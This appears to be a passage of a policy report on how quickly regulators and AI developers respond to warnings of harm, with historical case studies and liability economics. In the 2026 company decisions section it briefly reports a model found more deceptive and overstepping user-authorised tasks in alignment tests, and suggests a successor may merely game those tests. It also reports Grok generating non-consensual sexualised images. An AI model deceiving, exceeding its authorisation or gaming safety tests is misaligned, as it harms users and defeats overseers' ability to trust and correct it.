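Cornelißen notes that Regnier would not say when OpenAI's report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether it came without undue delay. The Commission had already faced criticism over the Hugging Face attack. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post.

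A lack of expertise may limit the Commission more than its legal powers do. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The EU's cybersecurity agency can help, and by September it was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But a few dozen people would struggle to examine every major model thoroughly, and a developer that disputes a finding will know its own model far better than they do.

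National authorities in the EU can sometimes act faster under older laws. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it used Italians' personal data. Two days later, dissatisfied with the reply, the authority ordered the company to stop processing that data. The order addressed a privacy problem, though, and data protection law would be poorly suited to dealing with a model that could help someone build a weapon.

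### From a reported harm to an official response

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so its regulators also depend on broader laws. Ofcom used one in January 2026, when people were asking Grok, the chatbot on the social media platform X, to alter photographs of women and children so that they appeared undressed. Victims and journalists reported the images, which anyone on X could see.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. On 12 January it opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue. Two days later X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Ofcom welcomed the change but kept the investigation open.

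The response was fast for a regulator, but the harm continued during the response lag (the time from the start of a harm to effective action). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December. X's announcement came 16 days after that period began, and reporters found that Grok's separate app would still make such images.

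Ofcom's investigation was only part of the pressure on X. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok by the time the investigation began, and California's attorney general opened an inquiry on the day X announced the change. Still, X changed its product before any British authority ordered it to, much as agencies sometimes respond to a hearing because of what Congress might do next. It helped that the harm was visible and illegal, and that X could restrict the feature without withdrawing the whole model.

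### Agreeing on the response in advance

Ofcom, the Commerce Department and the Commission had no tripwire that would have committed them to a response in advance, so once the alarm had sounded they all still had to decide what to do.

Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, described how this could work for AI in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer commits to having specific safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain level of ability, and to delaying the model if they aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure customers couldn't easily get that help from it.

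People can support the commitment without agreeing on when the danger will arrive. Someone who thinks it is decades away can accept the commitment because it should require very little until then, and someone who expects it next year gets a plan. The commitment also removes some of the embarrassment that Yudkowsky described, since an employee who calls for a delay is only asking the company to follow its own rules.

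Anthropic published a policy of this kind in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. Anthropic applied its policy in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections. It had no proof that the model had crossed the threshold, but it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons.

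Under voluntary commitments, the AI developer usually sets the warning threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and carries out the response. It can also change the rules. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. This is understandable, since holding back alone might achieve little, but the company could then loosen its commitment when competition is most intense. Karnofsky himself saw voluntary commitments as a step towards regulation.

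### Three company decisions in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

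Of the three decisions, this one is the closest to a working tripwire. A test found a problem before release, so OpenAI called off the product launch. However, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had set the standard in advance or how far short the model fell. The loss also wasn't very large, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That model may have been safer or just better at passing the tests.

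On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research, which METR thought the company's July models might already have crossed. Anthropic said it based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this because it applies if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it.

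Acting on an expectation can shorten the response lag. If safeguards take six months to build, a company that waits until it can measure the danger will be six months late. But an expectation is harder to check than a test result, and a company could also put off a declaration by saying that it didn't yet expect the acceleration. Anthropic made the statement in a securities filing, which may matter because American law lets investors sue over misleading statements in such documents. That gives the company a reason to be accurate, though the law is meant to protect investors' money, not the public's safety.

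On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

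The delay shows that a developer can act without waiting for an accident. But Anthropic's leaders chose it themselves, and no outsider could have required it or could stop them from ending it early. With a tripwire, everyone would have known beforehand when training had to stop and what the company had to do before restarting.

The delay may also have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research was continuing, and its competitors had not promised to wait. The six weeks could still be worthwhile if Anthropic used them to find a flaw in its security or its alignment methods.

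## What the record of earlier technologies shows

Most official responses to warnings about AI are too recent to evaluate. Older technologies have longer records, and the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) is the best-known attempt to learn from them. For each case study, the agency asked specialists to date the early warnings, trace how governments used or ignored them, and describe the costs and benefits.

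According to *Twelve late lessons*, the summary chapter of the European Environment Agency's volume, effective action often came years or decades after someone had identified the problem, and in some cases more than a century after. In many cases the information existed well before governments acted, but it didn't reach decision-makers, or they discounted it.

Two of the five cases below, asbestos and ozone-depleting chemicals, come from that volume. The other three are medicines, recombinant DNA and social media.

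### Medicines

Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, an American company could sell a new medicine without testing whether it was safe. In the 1930s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) exhibited harmful products that were all legal, and a reporter named the exhibition the American Chamber of Horrors. A bill to replace the act spent five years in Congress. Ballentine (1981) writes in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that by 1937 the two sides had settled most of their disagreements but Congress still hadn't acted.

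In 1937 the Massengill company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a new antibacterial drug, as a liquid. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* describes how its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's appearance, taste and smell, and approved it. By September Massengill had shipped 240 gallons of Elixir Sulfanilamide. In October doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported the first deaths.

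The FDA had no power to act against a drug for being dangerous. It could seize Massengill's only because the drug was sold as an "elixir", which had to contain alcohol, and it had none. Almost all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search, and they recovered all but about six gallons, which killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The Scientist estimates that the search saved up to 4,000 lives, roughly the number the rest of the batch would have killed at the same rate.

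President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. According to the FDA's own history, the public outcry pushed the bill through Congress and reshaped its drug provisions. Companies now had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* explains that the FDA had mainly confiscated adulterated drugs until then, and afterwards spent more and more of its time evaluating new ones.

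Thalidomide tested that law two decades later. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in October 1957, and other companies later sold it in dozens of countries. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell it in the United States.

The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought Merrell had poor evidence that thalidomide was safe. The 1938 law let a company start selling a drug after 60 days unless the agency objected, so she kept objecting. When she read a British doctor's letter to a medical journal about nerve damage in patients on thalidomide, she asked Merrell about it, and then asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

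In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, told Grünenthal he suspected that thalidomide was causing severe birth defects, often missing or shortened limbs. The company withdrew the drug in West Germany less than two weeks later. But it had been on sale there for four years, and the usual estimate is that it harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States. Merrell had given doctors there about 2.5 million tablets in what it called a clinical trial, which did not need approval, and some of the children's mothers had received the drug that way.

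Countries that relied on reports of harm could act quickly once they had the right report, but they waited four years for it. Kelsey didn't know about the birth defects either, but she kept the drug off the market because Merrell had to prove it was safe and hadn't done so. A less stubborn reviewer could have let the 60 days run out. Kelsey also had some help from an alarm, the British doctor's warning about a different harm.

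News of her refusal reached the American public in July 1962, when a drug bill from Senator Estes Kefauver was in trouble in Congress. A stronger version became law that October. It required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and a drug could no longer go on sale just because the FDA had missed a deadline.

### Asbestos

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Under a microscope, the particles were sharp and jagged, like glass. Gee and Greenberg note in *Asbestos*, their chapter for the agency, that the authorities ignored her report and two similar ones from 1909 and 1910, although nobody had refuted them.

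In 1899 a London doctor, Montague Murray, treated an asbestos worker who said he was the only survivor of ten people from his workroom. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906. Nobody checked the man's story, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

Deane was a government inspector, so her warning came from a patrol, but it made no difference. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. They had money at stake and no reason to exaggerate, which should have made their refusal an unusually credible warning.

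The British government finally commissioned a proper study, which appeared in 1930. It found the lung disease asbestosis in a quarter of the 363 workers examined, and in two-thirds of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years. The true rates were probably higher, because the study left out people who had already quit through ill health. Dust controls followed in 1931, but the authorities brought only two prosecutions under them between then and 1968. The rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process and did not cover installation, although installers could face worse dust than manufacturing workers.

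Then researchers discovered that asbestos also caused cancer. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at a factory in Rochdale had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The company's directors had asked him to do the study, then tried to stop him from publishing it. In 1960 doctors in South Africa reported 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer, and traced all but two to asbestos. Some of the patients had been exposed only by playing on waste dumps as children. Britain did not ban all asbestos until 1999.

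These diseases take between 10 and 40 years to appear, so evidence of harm reflected the dust levels of decades earlier. Companies could always use the excuse that factories were now much cleaner, and nobody could prove them wrong for another 20 years. Murray had said something similar to the inquiry in 1906. Workers also reassured one another by pointing to the healthy pensioners at the company's annual party, but this left out those who had died of asbestosis.

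In 1982, a television documentary told the story of Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old woman who was dying of mesothelioma after working at an asbestos plant for a few months. Richard Doll and others criticised the programme as emotional and unscientific, but it prompted the government to carry out recommendations that an official inquiry had made three years earlier. In 1984, the government also tightened the limits on dust.

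By the mid-1990s asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain, and the number was still rising. Gee and Greenberg cite a study for Greenpeace that estimated a Dutch ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 people. The Dutch government expected 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030, so on these figures the earlier ban would have prevented about two-thirds of the harm.

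### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which protects the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. The warning was a prediction from chemistry, and nobody had yet measured any damage.

Consumers boycotted spray cans, and by 1978 the United States had banned most CFC aerosols. Canada and a few Nordic countries took similar steps. In 1979, according to the University of Leicester course notes *Ozone and CFC's*, the European Community reached a voluntary agreement to limit production. Cosmetic and household sprays had accounted for about 58 percent of CFC sales in 1976, so the bans covered a large part of CFC use in the countries that adopted them. But growth in other uses soon offset the reduction.

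The monitoring also went wrong when scientists running a satellite programme set aside its readings of severe ozone loss as suspect. A British team reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, a discovery the European Environment Agency describes as more or less an accident. Two years later, 26 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which has since phased out almost 99 percent of the production and use of ozone-depleting substances.

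Some countries banned aerosols on the basis of a theory, so the agency is unfair to them when it says that regulators neglected the problem until they had firm evidence of actual effects. The Open University points out in its teaching material that even in 1987, negotiators reached agreement before anyone had linked the ozone hole to CFCs or found a definite case of harm to people or ecosystems.

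Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, calculated what would have happened if companies around the world had started replacing CFCs in 1975, cutting their use in aerosols by 97 percent and making smaller cuts in other uses. The peak level of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine would have been about 20 percent lower over the middle latitudes and 30 percent lower over the poles. The ozone layer would have recovered 20 to 25 years sooner.

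However, the warning came too late to prevent all the harm, even though no one had yet observed any. The ozone hole would still have formed, because the main CFCs stay in the atmosphere for 50 to 100 years and a great deal had already escaped.

The scenario is optimistic in places. It assumes that mechanics everywhere were recovering and recycling coolant by 1978, but manufacturers didn't announce the equipment for cars until 1989. Willi and colleagues don't call the actual response unreasonable, since the science was uncertain in 1974 and nobody had a credible estimate of the costs.

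### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned him to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment.

The worry spread through the field, and in 1973 scientists at a conference wrote an open letter asking the US National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg went further and asked biologists everywhere to hold off on the most worrying experiments, which they did, as far as anyone knows.

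About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to restart the work. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and scientists would not do the most dangerous ones. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology, issued similar guidelines. A laboratory that broke them could lose its grants.

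Recombinant DNA research is not known to have made anyone ill, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1979. Some biologists, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the alarm had been false. Others think it was a sensible precaution at the time. Even if the alarm was false, it did little damage, because the pause was short and the NIH could loosen the rules as evidence came in.

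Conditions at Asilomar were unusually favourable for scientists to regulate themselves. The people who gave the warning were largely the people who had to act on it, and they had little commercial reason not to. Genentech, the first well-known company built on recombinant DNA, was founded only in 1976, the year after the conference. The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda, which made agreement easier. The NIH guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, and although Congress considered several bills to extend them to private companies, it passed none. AI developers face commercial pressure from customers and competitors that the scientists at Asilomar did not.

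### Social media

In 2017 the Royal Society for Public Health, a British charity, published a survey in which young people rated Instagram the worst of five platforms for their mental health. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on thousands of pages of internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied from Facebook, Instagram's owner. The documents included Facebook's own research on Instagram. According to one slide, the app made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls.

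Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that many teenagers found Instagram helpful. Within two weeks it paused its plans for a children's version, a quick concession like those it had made over Beacon. In October Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee. She had also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that Facebook had misled investors. Federal law protects people who make such complaints, but it had no comparable protection for an employee who reported that a legal product was bad for teenagers.

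Senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. In June 2026 the House passed its own package 267 to 117. That package left out the duty of care that senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) identified the competing Senate measure as an obstacle.

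A Senate committee then unanimously approved the Senate's version on 5 August (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). This version would require platforms to use "reasonable care" to avoid harming minors (MediaPost, 2026, *Senate Panel Advances Kids Safety Bills*). In mid-November, more than five years after Haugen testified, senators still hoped to pass online safety legislation as part of the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

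Congress did pass a narrower law, the Take It Down Act, in 2025. If someone asks a platform to remove an intimate image of them that was published without their consent, the platform must remove it within 48 hours.

Other governments have gone further. The EU adopted its Digital Services Act in 2022 and the UK its Online Safety Act in 2023. Haugen gave evidence to both parliaments, but the laws were already in preparation when she came forward. Australia has barred children under 16 from the main platforms since December 2025.

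It is unclear how much harm the American delay has done. The US National Academies concluded in 2023 that research had not shown that social media changes adolescents' health across the population, though social media could hurt some adolescents. If the average effect turns out to be small, Congress's slowness will look less serious, and Australia's ban could look like an overreaction.

### How the lags compare

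The response lag includes any time before the first warning, so the table splits it into two parts. It also counts the two medicines as separate episodes.

| Episode | First credible warning | From start of harm to warning | From warning to action | Harm in between | Rule that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, US | October 1937, doctors in Tulsa | Weeks | Weeks to recover the drug; 8 months to a new law | More than 100 deaths | Proof of safety before sale, 1938 |
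| Thalidomide, West Germany | November 1961, a paediatrician | About 4 years | Less than 2 weeks | More than 10,000 children worldwide | Stricter drug laws, including the US law of 1962 |
| Asbestos, UK | 1898, a factory inspector | Less than 20 years | 33 years to the first rules; 101 to a full ban | About 3,000 deaths a year by the 1990s | Dust limits, 1931; ban, 1999 |
| CFCs | 1974, two chemists | Warning came first | 4 years to the US aerosol ban; 13 to a treaty | Ozone hole and slower recovery | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
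| Recombinant DNA, US | 1973, scientists in the field | No known harm | 3 years | None known | NIH guidelines, 1976 |
| Social media and children, US | 2017, a British charity; 2021, a former employee | Unclear | No general federal law by mid-November 2026 | Disputed | Take It Down Act, 2025, on intimate images only |

Almost all of the delay in acting on thalidomide came before anyone had connected the drug to birth defects, so better detection would have helped, but a faster response to Lenz's warning would have saved very few children. With asbestos, almost all of the delay came after the danger was recognized, when the government already had the information and needed a reason to use it.

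In several of the cases, the harm turned an existing proposal into law. The 1938 drug bill was five years old, Kefauver's was already before Congress, and the dust limits of 1984 followed an inquiry's report. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. The short gap between the elixir deaths and the 1938 law is therefore misleading, because Congress could act so quickly only after years of arguing over the bill.

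### How the choice of cases affects the comparison

Most of these cases are famous because something went badly wrong. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* has the same slant. The second volume (2013) is a little more varied, and PreventionWeb counts five stories in it that show the benefits of a quick response. The agency accepts in the first volume's conclusions that too much caution can also be expensive, but a collection of ignored warnings can't show how large that expense is.

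Choosing the "first credible warning" with hindsight also makes the lags look longer. Deane's report stands out today because she was right, but British inspectors must have raised many other concerns in the 1890s that proved unfounded, and an official reading them all at the time could not easily have picked out hers. Measured from the 1930 study instead, the first asbestos rules took one year, not 33. The full ban still took 69 years, so asbestos regulation was not a success from any reasonable starting date.

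Some of the people who wrote the histories had taken part in the events. Gee had visited British asbestos plants as a trade union's safety adviser, and Greenberg had been a medical inspector of factories. They know the subject well, but a historian from the industry would probably have given more weight to the lives that asbestos saved by preventing fires.

### What went with a short lag

With only six episodes, nobody can separate the effect of one feature from the others. Still, some explanations fit the record better than others.

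A visible victim seems to help a lot when the harm follows quickly and looks unusual. Doctors could connect the elixir to deaths within days, and thalidomide's limb defects were so rare that a cluster of them stood out. Asbestos also had identifiable victims. In 1924 an inquest examined the death of Nellie Kershaw, who had worked at the Rochdale factory, and her doctor said he saw 10 to 12 such cases a year. But the deaths came slowly and one at a time, and tuberculosis or heart failure often confused the diagnosis. Recombinant DNA, however, got a quick response without any victims.

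Existing agencies helped when they could make credible threats. The NIH could withhold grants, and the FDA had inspectors across the country and a technicality it could use. Britain had factory inspectors throughout the asbestos case, but they rarely prosecuted. An agency that also supports the industry it regulates can delay the response. When mad cow disease appeared in British cattle in the 1980s, the agriculture ministry, which was responsible for both supporting farmers and protecting consumers, took about 17 months to tell the Department of Health.

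Regulators found it easier to act when substitutes were available, as the early bans on CFC sprays show. But a lack of substitutes is partly a result of weak rules, which may give companies little reason to look for them. Bell Laboratories began looking for a replacement for one CFC because it expected the Montreal Protocol, and after a year it had found one for half of the chemical's uses. Asbestos companies formed cartels that held back alternatives, some of which American oil refineries were already using in the 1940s.

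Concentrated opposition from industry is the explanation that best fits the long delays between warning and regulation. Massengill was a single company with an indefensible product, and the biologists at Asilomar worked in a field with hardly any industry. The asbestos companies, by contrast, were large, profitable and organised. CFC manufacturers also resisted for years, and the treaty became much easier to negotiate after the main American industry group accepted international limits in 1986.

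Social media allows a closer comparison, because the same Congress dealt with two bills about the same companies. Young victims spoke publicly in support of the Take It Down Act, Meta and several other large platforms backed it, and it became law less than a year after senators introduced it. Grieving parents campaigned for the Kids Online Safety Act, but most of the big platforms opposed it or stayed quiet, and it has been before Congress for more than four years. Industry opposition only partly explains the difference. The Kids Online Safety Act would impose a duty to prevent harm, which is much broader than the Take It Down Act's duty to remove particular pictures. Civil liberties groups also opposed the Kids Online Safety Act because they feared that platforms would remove lawful speech to protect themselves.

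## When early warning can replace prior regulation

Kreps's examples suggest that outsiders can often keep a company in check without a new law. Economists have long studied a similar choice, between safety rules and legal liability, which makes whoever caused a harm pay for it afterwards. Liability works much like a fire alarm. Courts do nothing until a victim complains, but the prospect of a complaint gives companies a reason to be careful. Early warning has the advantage that a sentinel can speak up before anyone gets hurt, whereas a court usually needs an injury. Otherwise the two tend to fail under the same conditions.

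### Liability after harm or rules before it

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that determine which works better:

- whether companies or regulators know more about the danger
- whether a company could pay for all the harm it might do
- how likely it is to escape a lawsuit
- how much each system costs to run

Companies usually know their own products best, which favours liability. A regulator who can't tell riskier companies from safer ones has to set one standard for all of them. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), the best single standard suits a company of average risk, so safer companies spend too much on precautions and riskier ones too little. Liability lets each company choose its own precautions. But regulators sometimes know things that companies don't. For example,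 a government may know more than an AI developer about how terrorist groups try to get weapons.

Liability gives too little incentive when companies can't pay or victims don't sue. In the model, an accident does harm h, the company has assets y, and victims sue with probability q. If an accident happens, the company expects to pay:

q × (the smaller of h and y)

Suppose an AI company with $10 billion in assets could cause an accident that does $100 billion of harm, and the victims would have an even chance of tracing it to the company and suing. An accident would then cost the company $5 billion on average. A safeguard that costs $200 million and makes the accident one percentage point less likely would save society $1 billion on average but the company only $50 million, so the company has no financial reason to buy it.

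Courts can make up for missing lawsuits by awarding more in damages. If victims sue only half the time, doubling the damages restores the incentive to prevent accidents (Shavell 2008, *Liability for Accidents*). But raising damages from $100 billion to $200 billion adds no incentive for a company that can't pay the original $100 billion (a "judgment-proof" company). Remedies include safety regulation and requiring anyone who takes part in a dangerous activity to hold a minimum amount of assets. No company could pay for a pandemic, though the largest AI companies could pay for most accidents.

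Victims are unlikely to sue if they can't trace the harm to its source, or if the harm is spread so widely that nobody has much to gain from suing. Both problems are common with pollution, and the first already occurs with AI. For two months, the Philadelphia police didn't know that an AI model had sent them a false tip, so they could not have sued anyone over it during that time.

Liability tends to cost less to administer than regulation. Shavell (2012) points out in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that a regulator has to check whether companies are complying even when nothing has gone wrong, while courts only have to examine a company after an accident. But lawsuits are expensive. Some estimates put their administrative costs at a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

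Shavell concluded in 1984 that societies had mostly been right to leave ordinary accidents to the courts and directly regulate serious hazards to health and the environment. By the same reasoning, a business that loses money because a chatbot gave it bad advice can be left to sue, since it knows what happened and the developer can pay. Lawsuits would not be enough if a model helped someone start an epidemic, because the victims would not know the model was involved and the developer could not pay for the harm.

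### Using both at once

Governments often combine prior regulation with liability for harm. American drug companies must test a medicine before selling it, and patients can still sue them if it causes harm. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) offered an explanation for using both in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*. They argued that liability can fail when a company doesn't know what a court will expect of it, even if the company would be sued and could pay the damages.

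Under the negligence rule, a company pays for an accident only if a court finds that it took too little care. Past cases show roughly how much care is enough for a familiar danger such as driving, but nobody can be sure how much is enough for a new technology. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen gave genetic engineering as an example in a 1987 working paper.

This uncertainty can lead the company to take more care than is worthwhile, because extra care makes it less likely to lose in court. It can also lead the company to take too little care, because a careless company might still win in court and so doesn't bear the full expected harm. The first effect is stronger when the uncertainty is small, and the second when it is large. Uncertainty tends to be large for a new technology, so companies with one will tend to take too little care.

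Even a fairly undemanding safety rule can correct this. In an invented example, a company thinks a court has a 50 percent chance of demanding only light precautions, a 10 percent chance of demanding moderate ones, a 30 percent chance of demanding thorough ones and a 10 percent chance of demanding extreme ones.

| Precautions | What they cost | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Company's expected cost under liability alone | Company's expected cost if a rule requires moderate precautions |
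|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 2 | 60 | 62 | 32 | Not allowed |
| Moderate | 10 | 30 | 40 | 22 | 34 |
| Thorough | 30 | 5 | 35 | 30.5 | 31 |
| Extreme | 60 | 2 | 62 | 60 | 60 |

Under liability alone, the company takes moderate precautions, although thorough ones would be best for society. A rule that requires only moderate precautions leads the company to take thorough ones, even though it already meets the requirement. With the rule in place, the company knows that no court will accept less than moderate precautions. The chance that a court will want more than that rises from 40 to 80 percent, so the company switches to thorough precautions.

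This is why Kolstad and colleagues say that a regulator who can also rely on liability should set the safety standard below the level of care she wants. Shavell reaches a similar conclusion in his 1983 model, but for a different reason. Liability already makes some of the riskier companies do more than the rule requires, so the regulator can set a lower standard that is less wasteful for the safer ones.

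The result depends heavily on how companies interpret the rule. If courts treated compliance as a complete defence, the company in the example would stop at moderate precautions. American courts did not treat it that way, according to the 1987 paper. A law that gave AI developers immunity in exchange for meeting a modest safety standard would remove the incentive that makes such a standard work.

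A safety standard can also do harm if liability already makes companies too careful, because it makes them even more careful. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment also titled *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the original argument needed one more assumption, which they considered mild.

Kolstad and colleagues would use rules alone when no lawsuit could succeed. They had in mind harms spread so thinly that a victim may not notice her share, and harms so new that people suspect a catastrophe but can't say who would suffer or how. Some of the dangers people fear from AI fit the second description.

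### Collingridge's dilemma and the value of waiting

Early in a technology's life, governments can easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He recommended choosing technologies, and ways of introducing them, that people could still correct after discovering a mistake, because he didn't think better forecasting would solve the dilemma.

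The UN's scientific panel on AI described nearly the same problem in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel said policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear.

An alarm system helps with half of the dilemma because a government can learn about the harm sooner, but it doesn't make a product that millions of people rely on any easier to withdraw. Google could easily switch off Gemini's image generator, but a hospital that had replaced its night staff with an AI system would find it much harder to switch that system off.

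In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why the possibility of permanent harm makes waiting more valuable. Suppose a technology has an 80 percent chance of being safe and worth 40, and a 20 percent chance of doing 100 of permanent damage. Releasing it now is worth 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 = 12 on average, which is better than never releasing it. But if a year of testing would reveal whether it is harmful and reduce the benefits of a safe technology by only 4, waiting is worth 0.8 × 36 = 28.8, more than twice as much as releasing it now.

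If the developer could instead withdraw a harmful product after only 10 of damage, releasing it now would be worth 30, slightly more than waiting. The technology is equally likely to be harmful in both cases, but in this one the developer can act on the information once they have it.

Delaying a product's release is useful only if somebody learns something in the meantime. Laboratory tests can reveal some dangers, but others appear only when many people use a product in ways its makers didn't expect. In those cases, people can learn more from a small or gradual release than from another year of testing. Rules can also be hard to reverse, because established companies adapt to them and may defend them against newcomers.

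Liability works especially poorly for deaths, because no payment can compensate the person who died. According to *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, negligence law alone is inefficient when compensation can only be partial, and the best policy may combine it with safety standards. Likewise, a warning that arrives only after people have died can't make up for their deaths.

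### A simple cost comparison

The following comparison is only an illustration, with invented numbers. The threshold rule for a single warning helps a legislator decide whether to act on it. Here she has to decide, before anything has gone wrong, whether to rely on warnings or write rules. Relying on warnings is cheaper when:

p(hL + D) + A < R + pr

- p is the chance that the technology is harmful.
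- h is the harm it does each year until someone stops it.
- L is the response lag in years.
- D is any irreversible harm it does before the response.
- A is the cost of the alarm system.
- R is the cost of the rules, including useful products that they delay or prevent.
- r is the harm that happens despite the rules.

Let p = 0.2, h = 10, A = 1, R = 8 and r = 5. The loss under the rules is then 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 in every case below.

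| Case | Cost of relying on warnings | Cost of rules | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year lag, nothing irreversible | 5 | 9 | Warnings |
| Five-year lag, nothing irreversible | 11 | 9 | Rules |
| Two-year lag, irreversible harm of 100 | 25 | 9 | Rules |

With no irreversible harm, relying on early warning costs the same as prior regulation when the lag between warning and response is four years. With a two-year lag, the two options cost the same when the irreversible harm is 20. So early warning with a fast response is enough for some technologies, but not for those that could cause large irreversible harm.

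The first case also assumes that somebody always raises the alarm. Suppose that when nobody does, the harm continues for 20 years. If the chance of this is more than about 11 percent, the average lag exceeds four years and prior regulation becomes the better choice. Missed hazards can therefore matter more than the speed of the usual response, as they did with thalidomide.

Irreversible harm doesn't always justify rules. If rules kept so many useful products off the market that R was 30, the total loss in the third case would be 31 with rules and 25 with reliance on warnings. Someone who thinks AI will soon cure major diseases will estimate a high R. She could accept the same estimate of the danger as a supporter of strict rules and still prefer to rely on warnings.

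Like the threshold rule, the formula is least useful for the most serious risks, because nobody has a reliable estimate of p or D for an AI catastrophe. It can still help people identify which number they disagree about.

### Which AI harms suit early warning

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) groups the emerging dangers of AI into misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society. These groups describe where a harm comes from, but whether warning is enough depends more on how fast, visible and reversible the harm is. The table sorts some of the main harms by these three properties. The last column is a matter of judgement.

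| Harm | How fast the damage happens | Who would notice | Whether anyone can undo it | What seems to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or offensive answers | At once | Users | Usually | Warnings, with liability for serious losses |
| Sexual images of people who did not consent | Hours | Victims, if they find the images | Partly, because copies spread | Rules on what tools may produce, and fast removal |
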